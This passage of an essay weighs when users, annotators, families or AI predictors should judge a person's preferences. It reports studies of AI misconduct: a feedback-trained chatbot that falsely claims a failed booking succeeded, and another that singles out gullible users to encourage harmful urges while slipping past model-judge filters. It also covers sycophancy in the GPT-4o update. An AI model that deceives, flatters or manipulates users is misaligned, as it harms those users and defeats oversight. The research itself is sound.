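Even a careful choice reflects only what the user could notice when making it. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 16% of Arena users put no weight on judged accuracy. If two answers are otherwise alike, the average user picks a fully accurate one over one that scores 7 out of 10 for accuracy only 57% of the time. An answer that is one standard deviation longer wins 60% of the time.

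The 16% estimate is less reliable than it seems. A language model scored the accuracy of the answers, and a second model placed only 81% of them in the same broad band (low, middle or high) as the first did. The estimate also assumes that nobody prefers inaccurate answers. Without that assumption, the data are equally consistent with 10% of users mildly preferring them.

A zero weight on accuracy doesn't mean that someone is indifferent to the truth, either. Somebody who asks when a visa expires presumably doesn't know, so if two answers give different dates with equal confidence, she can't tell which is right. She might vote for the friendlier answer, and a system that took her vote at face value would infer that she values friendliness over accuracy.

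Some people prefer flattery even after trying the alternatives. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose which to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Wanting to feel understood is a real preference, but a company that treats these choices as ratings of the advice will train its chatbot for the wrong thing.

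### The GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update of April 2025, described earlier, went wrong in a similar way. OpenAI admitted in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account a few days later, it added that the update's changes, including the new signal from users' clicks, had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

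Before the launch, OpenAI had also asked its own expert testers to try the model, and some thought its behaviour felt slightly off. The automated tests looked good, but none specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI followed the trial users' feedback and launched the model, a decision it now calls "the wrong call". It has since said that concerns about a model's behaviour can block a launch even when the user data look good.

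This is the company's own early assessment, and several changes were made at the same time, so it can't show how much of the sycophancy came from the clicks. Two studies from late 2026 suggest that human feedback is only partly responsible for sycophancy in general.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. Since these models learned from fixed preference datasets, the result doesn't rule out a larger effect from a continuing stream of users' clicks. But it suggests that a company could ignore clicks and still end up with a sycophantic model.

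In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined the preferences themselves. In Arena votes, people preferred the more agreeable answer of a pair only 8.6 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one, and much of this preference for agreement appeared where the user was right.

The gap was much larger when users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, such as who was at fault in a quarrel. Arena voters then favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. Annotators for Community Alignment, a dataset that samples people from five countries, favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points. The two groups saw different conversations and had different tasks, so their roles may not explain the whole difference. Anthropic's crowdworkers, who judged in the role of the user, favoured the more agreeable answer by only 3.4 points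 on such claims.

### Models that learn whom to manipulate

A system that can learn which users prefer answers with tables can also learn which users reward bad advice. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

In one scenario, the chatbot tried to book a flight for the user and the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating when the chatbot reported it. During training, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

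In another, users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, such as taking drugs. The researchers made a small share of the users gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and these users gave it good ratings when it encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A random sample of 50 conversations would include, on average, only one from this group.

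Using other language models as judges to remove problematic conversations from the training data helped in some scenarios, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change.

All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to be exploitable. The experiment shows what this kind of training can produce if such users exist, but it doesn't measure how common the problem is in real products. Personal information may add to the risk even without further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

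A milder conflict between ratings and users' interests appears in real conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average.

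In about 50 cases, users sent partners, exes or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many later regretted it. One wrote, "I should have listened to my own intuition". Ratings collected before the messages were sent would not have reflected that regret.

### Ratings after the outcome

One remedy is to ask for the rating later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained two versions of a shopping chatbot, with a language model playing the customer and rating the conversations. It rated one version's conversations as soon as they ended, and the other's after seeing a simulated outcome, such as whether the television it had bought had the required resolution. A chatbot can raise an immediate rating by exaggerating what a product does, but exaggeration won't help once the customer has seen what it bought.

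The researchers then had 200 people shop with one version or the other. Participants rated the chatbot, found out whether anything they had bought met their requirements, and rated the chatbot again. Buyers could then keep or return the item, and the researchers used these choices to calculate the regret rate.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
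| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The second row shows that one of the chatbots had been misleading its customers, even though the two look equally good in the first row.

Shopping suits this method because the buyer soon learns whether the product has the promised feature. The woman who wants to resign on Friday might need a year to find out how it went, and she will never know what would have happened if she had stayed. Later ratings also depend on people discovering that something went wrong. Sharma and colleagues describe roughly 50 other cases in which users came to believe conspiracy theories or other falsehoods that the chatbot had validated, and acted on them. Most of these users still believed the falsehoods when the conversation ended, so they might still have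 given the chatbot the highest rating a month later.

OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. When advice takes a long time to show results, a company could at least ask the user for a second rating a few days later, after showing her the strongest objection to the answer she preferred. If she still prefers that answer, her choice is better evidence of what she values than her first click, though it still won't reveal a fact that neither she nor the company knows.

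### When an outside judge is the better guide

Users are the best judges of length, layout and tone, because whether they like these things is most of what matters. An outside judge is better when a good answer depends on something the user can't see at the time, such as a failed booking or a wrong date. An outside judge is also better when an answer can influence the rating by flattering or misleading the user, since a high rating may then only show that the flattery or misleading claim worked.

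The outsider has to know more than the user or be less exposed to the influence. Someone who checks the official visa rules will spot the wrong date, which another annotator who reads the same two answers and knows no more than the user would miss. A person with no stake in a quarrel may judge it more fairly than the user, which is one possible reason for the difference between Arena voters and the Community Alignment annotators. Model judges can help, but Williams and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on them alone.

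A company can use both kinds of judge by learning personal weights for style while giving accuracy the same weight for everyone. It might not lose much by doing so, since the instructions Fradkin and colleagues gave Gemini covered only style and still produced a predicted win rate of 68%.

Warmth and bluntness are harder to classify because they often come with agreement. The woman who wants to resign has picked blunt answers before, and she would pick the blunt "yes" now. To find out why, the system could show her a blunt "no" next to a gentle "yes". If she picks the "no", she probably values bluntness. If she picks the "yes", she may have liked the agreement all along. In either case, her clicks should decide how bluntly the chatbot speaks, and someone who knows her pension's rules should check what it says about Friday.

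## Deciding when a stand-in's judgment may settle the matter

Knowing what a person wants doesn't by itself entitle someone to decide for her. Someone who knows the rules of a pension scheme may give a user better advice about resigning than one could infer from her clicks, but he may not resign on her behalf. Suppose a statistician could predict a father's treatment choices 90% of the time, while the father's daughter could do so only 68% of the time. The hospital would have good reason to consult the statistician, but it wouldn't follow that the statistician should decide, just as a neighbour who always guesses how you'll vote may not fill in your ballot.

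Accuracy can still affect who should decide. A daughter who ignored everything her father had told her would have a weaker claim to speak for him.

### Who patients want to decide

Most patients want their families to make decisions for them if they can't decide for themselves. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022) cites several studies in which a majority said so. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients*, a 2026 review, found the same preference in over half of the patients studied, and more often in Asian populations. Most older Korean and Japanese adults preferred to leave medical decisions to their families, while Western patients leaned more towards deciding alone or jointly.

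Frey, Hertwig and Herzog (2014), in *Surrogate Decision Making*, asked 618 mostly young people online and 50 people from retirement homes to rank six ways of making an urgent treatment decision. Participants imagined being either an incapacitated patient or a patient's relative. Both samples put a surrogate chosen by the patient first, followed by a family discussion and a family vote. A doctor and a surrogate assigned by law ranked lower, and a statistical rule came last.

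The low rank of the legally assigned surrogate is awkward for the many hospitals that rely on one. People apparently care about choosing a surrogate themselves, even though they often choose the person the law would have assigned. In a second study by Frey and colleagues, the chosen and legally assigned surrogates were the same person in 41% of cases.

That second study tested how accurately members of 64 Swiss families could predict a relative's treatment choices. One member of each family said which treatments they would want in 24 scenarios. The others predicted those answers separately, then discussed their predictions and agreed on a joint one.

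| Who predicted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The surrogate the patient had chosen | 68% |
| The surrogate the law would assign | 70% |
| The family, after a discussion | 71% |
| The family, by majority vote | 72% |
| A family member picked at random | 67% |

These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance, so a patient can have whichever family procedure he prefers without any clear loss of accuracy. With every procedure, families were no more than about 60% accurate on the eight scenarios that divided patients most evenly.

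Patients also care about how a decision affects their relatives. Howard and colleagues cite research in which about a third of surrogates in intensive care developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress, as did nearly 82% of those who made end-of-life decisions. Even so, Howard and colleagues report that most patients would choose a more accurate procedure over one that spares the family stress. No single goal comes first for a clear majority of patients.

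Many patients would accept a computer's help with treatment decisions. Wendler, Wesley and colleagues surveyed 1,169 patients at a specialist hospital in *Do patients want their families or their doctors to make treatment decisions*. When asked to imagine losing capacity in a car accident, 78.9% wanted a preference predictor used in the decision and 15.2% opposed it, according to Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025) in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*. This is compatible with the statistical rule coming last in Frey and colleagues' rankings, because a patient can want his daughter to decide and also want her to consult a good prediction first.

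### Delegation and missing preferences

The psychiatrist and bioethicist Scott Kim defended surrogates in 2014 by questioning whether prediction is their main job. He argued that some people have no preference to predict, and that many others exercise their autonomy by trusting a relative's judgment instead of trying to control the decision themselves.

The claim about missing preferences is plausible because many people change their answers when researchers ask again. If a man has never formed a view about feeding tubes, nobody can be right or wrong about his view, and a predicted 55% chance that he would refuse one only describes other people. Somebody still has to choose for him, but his lack of a view doesn't show that his daughter should do it, unless he wanted her to. The claim also doesn't apply to everyone, since many patients give stable answers.

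Delegation gives a better reason to rely on a surrogate. If a patient told her "I trust you to decide", she can follow his wishes without guessing what he would have chosen. The rankings support this reason for surrogates whom patients pick, but much less for relatives who get the role because they are next on a legal list.

Patients can also mean different things when they delegate a decision. A patient who tells a daughter "Do what you think is best" lets her use her own judgment, while one who says "Do what I would want" needs her to judge the patient's wishes accurately. Evidence that most patients value accuracy above sparing their families suggests that many mean the second. Hospital forms on which patients name a surrogate should therefore also have them state how much freedom the surrogate has.

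Surrogates often claim the freedom to use their own judgment. Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had recently made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult, and 24 said the surrogate should decide whether to use a predictor. Some said they based their decisions on the patient's best interests. Hammami and colleagues cite a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. A father who wants his wishes followed should find out in advance whether his daughter would follow them.

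### The dispute over predictors

Of the 26 surrogates, 21 supported using a predictor if it made them more accurate. Several liked having a starting point, and one said it might be reassuring to know that other people had contributed to it. The critics' reasons included a preference for whatever was medically best and a fear of discrimination. A few people, including some supporters, worried that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care.

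Refolo and colleagues reviewed 16 publications and found more arguments against AI predictors than for them. The objections included bias, loss of privacy and damage to the family's role. The count is a poor guide to which side is right, because half of the publications were commentaries and one strong argument can outweigh several weak ones.

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, the philosopher Beatrice Marchegiani presents a dilemma for the personalised predictor, or P4. Her example is Alice, who has severe brain damage after a car crash and left no directive. If Alice had recently messaged a close friend that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and dependent on a machine, her family could read the message and the P4 would be unnecessary. If she had never written anything relevant, the P4 would still produce an answer, but it would be unhelpful because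 it would come from patterns in other people's text.

Marchegiani also considers a case where the evidence is mixed. Alice spent most of her life in a church that condemned withdrawing life support, and she often repeated its teaching. Recently she told a friend she had doubts, but told her family nothing had changed. A P4 trained on all this text would probably repeat the view she expressed most often. Marchegiani would instead build a search tool that shows the family what Alice wrote on both sides, with the date, source and surrounding conversation.

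Earp and colleagues published their defence of the P4 four weeks earlier, so they address this argument only indirectly. They point out that a P4's output could include reasons, such as an email in which the patient told a friend that he would never want to live without being able to communicate. They also expect that developers could adjust how strongly a model reflects the patient's own text. They want to settle such questions by building and testing a prototype.

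A P4 that cites an email is more useful than one that only gives an answer, but somebody would have to check that the email exists and that the model describes it accurately. In that case, most of the benefit comes from finding the email rather than from predicting what the patient would want. The strongest remaining case for a P4 is a patient who left many weak hints but no clear statement. A model might combine those hints better than a tired family could, though nobody has shown that it does.

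Reading the messages the search tool finds might not help Alice's family, just as reading directives didn't help the surrogates in Ditto and colleagues' trial. It is therefore too early to call a P4 unnecessary whenever relevant messages exist. A fair trial would give some families the messages, some a prediction and some neither. The search tool would also expose more of Alice's private life, since a search for her views on life support could turn up messages about an affair.

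Another difficulty is deciding what a P4 should predict. Earp and colleagues accept a critic's suggestion that it should predict the patient's deeper values and not just the choice he would make. If a man would refuse an intravenous drug only because he is terrified of needles, they don't think his doctors should withhold it once he is unconscious. This is reasonable, but it makes the P4 much harder to test. If the man refuses a treatment that the P4 predicted he would want, its developers could claim that the prediction reflected his values better than his refusal did. Someone has to decide which of his choices reflect his values, because an accuracy score can't show that.

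*Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* raises the opposite worry that, if a P4 worked as well as its supporters hope, surrogates and doctors might have a moral or even legal duty to follow it and could no longer turn to the patient's best interests. That duty would follow only if accuracy alone gave a stand-in the right to decide. Earp and colleagues want families and doctors to remain responsible, and would let families decline the tool unless the patient was known to want it used. Howard and colleagues suggest a middle course in which doctors propose the predicted treatment and the surrogate can object.

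The most promising use of a P4 may be before the patient loses capacity. Earp and colleagues mention a proposal for a P4 to draft an advance directive, which the patient would then correct and approve. The directive would express his own decision, and his corrections would show how often the P4 had been wrong. He would still have to read the draft carefully, because people can approve a plausible draft without thinking.

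### What gives annotators a say

A father can name his daughter as his surrogate, and the law may give her the role if he doesn't. Chatbot users don't choose their annotators or delegate anything to them. They don't know who the annotators are and can't replace one whose judgment they dislike. Users who accept a chatbot's terms of service may permit the company to train it on strangers' choices, but they aren't asking those strangers to decide what they would want.

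The three roles that Coyne describes give a company different reasons to follow annotators' judgments. Under *extension*, annotators apply the designers' views. Under *evidence*, they help to establish a fact, either about the world or about what a community believes. Under *authority*, their decision counts because they represent the public. Each reason calls for a different way of running the work:

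| | Extension | Evidence about the world | Evidence about a community's views | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Selection** | People who judge as the designers would | People with relevant knowledge | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | A random or representative sample |
| **Instructions** | Ask what fits company policy | Ask what is true | Ask what most people would think | Ask what the system should be allowed to do |
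| **Validation** | Compare with the designers' answers | Check whether annotators agree | Don't treat disagreement as error | Don't treat disagreement as error |
| **Aggregation** | A majority label is usually enough | A majority label is usually enough | Keep the percentages | Use a fair voting rule, perhaps majority rule |

If a company recruits a representative panel and then removes everyone who disagrees with its staff, the panel no longer represents the public. Coyne warns that a company could also advertise its annotators' independence while keeping control, which would make it look less responsible for the chatbot's behaviour than it is.

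Coyne recommends treating annotators' judgments of factual accuracy as evidence about the world, and their judgments of offensiveness as evidence about a community's views. Annotators with authority should decide whether a chatbot takes sides in a political controversy. Tone can mostly follow the designers' preferences, because there is no correct tone and the company owns the product.

The argument about tone shows that a company may choose a house style, as a newspaper does, but not that the style suits the reader. If the company promises an assistant that adapts to its user, the user's request for bluntness should normally override the house style.

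Coyne thinks a lone annotator has no authority, and that a group gains some only if it represents the public and the company agrees to respect its decisions. Even that group's authority has limits. It could reasonably decide whether a chatbot may argue for or against assisted dying, but it would have no special claim to decide whether one woman wants a two-line answer about her job.

Kim's defence of surrogates therefore mostly fails for annotators. Users have not delegated any decisions to them. Many users do lack preferences about things like bullet points, but then the company can pick any sensible format without claiming to have discovered what users want.

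### Why the same mistake reaches so many people

A company could recruit a perfectly representative panel and still build an assistant that ignores a large minority. Suppose 70% of users want a gentle answer to a certain kind of prompt, 30% want a blunt one, and annotators' choices match that split. As in the earlier example of scattered errors, the reward model will score gentle answers about 0.85 points higher, and this gap still reflects the disagreement.

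The disagreement can disappear when the company trains the assistant to earn high scores. Companies usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and a number called β sets the strength of the penalty. If the original model wrote gentle and blunt answers equally often, and training worked perfectly, then

gentle answers / blunt answers = e^(0.85 / β).

| β | Share of gentle answers |
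|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 85% |
| 0.2 | 98.6% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% |

At a β of 0.2, a user who prefers blunt answers but never says so would get about 197 gentle answers to 200 such prompts. Coyne uses the term *majoritarian collapse* for failing to consider a minority's preferences when it matters ethically. He suggests that companies contribute to it by removing unusual annotators or averaging away their disagreement.

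Setting β to 1 would preserve the 70–30 split, but it wouldn't help much, because the assistant would give blunt answers at random. Like the stranger who projects, it would match the user only 58% of the time, compared with 70% if it were always gentle. The minority needs an assistant that can identify them from what they say or from their past choices.

Relatives' mistakes are more scattered, because each relative judges a different patient and knows different things about them. But in Frey and colleagues' study, relatives leaned towards predicting treatment, so their mistakes fell more heavily on patients who would refuse it. Their accuracy averaged 85% for scenarios in which most patients wanted treatment and 70% for those in which most refused. The family vote avoided this lean partly because the researchers counted ties as refusals. Counting ties as votes for treatment would have lowered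 the vote's accuracy from 71% to 64%.

A predictor used in every hospital would have the same problem as the chatbot, because it would misjudge the same kinds of patients everywhere. Even its accurate predictions could be troubling. Howard and colleagues cite evidence that some groups, including African Americans, prefer aggressive care at the end of life partly because they don't trust medical staff to do everything possible. A predictor could match that preference perfectly while the reason for the distrust remained.

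One advantage of repeated mistakes is that a company can correct them for everyone at once. To find them, it should measure accuracy separately for users who want different things.

### A decision procedure

Before using any stand-in, a company should separate the parts of a request that aren't about the user's preferences. Tests or experts should settle questions of fact. A representative panel can help set general rules for public controversies. If the user has already said what she wants, and it affects only her, the company doesn't need a stand-in.

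For the rest, the choice depends on four things:

| Method | Stakes | Disagreement between people | Can a mistake be undone? | What the company needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the user | High | High | No, or only at some cost | A question she can answer |
| Follow the majority | Low | Low | Yes | Choices made by many users |
| Use annotators | Low, or moderate if someone checks the result | Low among people with the relevant skill | Yes | Evidence that their judgments match users' choices or the facts |
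| Use a personal model | Low | High | Yes | Enough of the user's own choices on similar prompts |

If the conditions conflict, high stakes and irreversible mistakes should count most. A personal model should also beat the majority's choice on new prompts before anyone relies on it.

Asking has a cost too, because nobody wants to answer five questions before getting a recipe. A rough rule is to ask when

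chance of guessing wrong × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking.

Suppose answering a question from the assistant takes the user 10 seconds. If the assistant has a 30% chance of choosing the wrong length, and asking for a new version takes 20 seconds, guessing wastes 6 seconds on average, so it should guess. If it has only a 1% chance of deleting the wrong records, but restoring them would take five hours, guessing wastes 180 seconds on average, so it should ask. Harms such as grief or a lost friendship are hard to convert into seconds, but the same comparison still roughly works.

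Suppose a user asks an assistant for a program that removes duplicate customers from a list. Tests can show whether it runs and removes the right entries, so no one's taste matters there. Experienced programmers can judge whether the code is easy to maintain. Most users probably want a short explanation, and a personal model could learn that this user prefers none. But the assistant should ask whether two people who share an email address count as duplicates, because only the user knows. It should ask again before deleting anything from a live database.

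A user wants to write a condolence letter to a colleague whose mother has died. Most people would want the letter to be short and warm, and an annotator can spot a tactless sentence. But people differ about religious language, and the colleague's preference matters most. The user stands in for the colleague, whom she knows far better than any annotator does. Since a draft is easy to change, the assistant can write one without religious language and ask whether the family would welcome some. It could also use her earlier letters to match her style. She should read the letter before sending it, because an apology won't fully undo the hurt a bad one causes.

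**Advice on a contested moral choice.** The daughter from the coma scenario asks a chatbot whether it would be wrong to tell the staff not to restart her father's heart. His doctors are the right people to explain his chances. Annotators can judge whether the answer is clear, kind and fair to both sides, but they have no standing to choose for her or her father. A personal model could help with the tone but shouldn't choose the conclusion, because her past clicks may reflect only what she likes to hear, and it is her father's life that depends on the decision.

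The chatbot could tell her that most people say they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a permanent coma, as long as it adds that this is weak evidence about one man. It should then ask what he told her, and whether he wanted her to follow his wishes or use her own judgment. If he said more than once that doctors should keep treating him whatever happened, and never took it back, that answers her question better than the survey, the annotators or the chatbot can.
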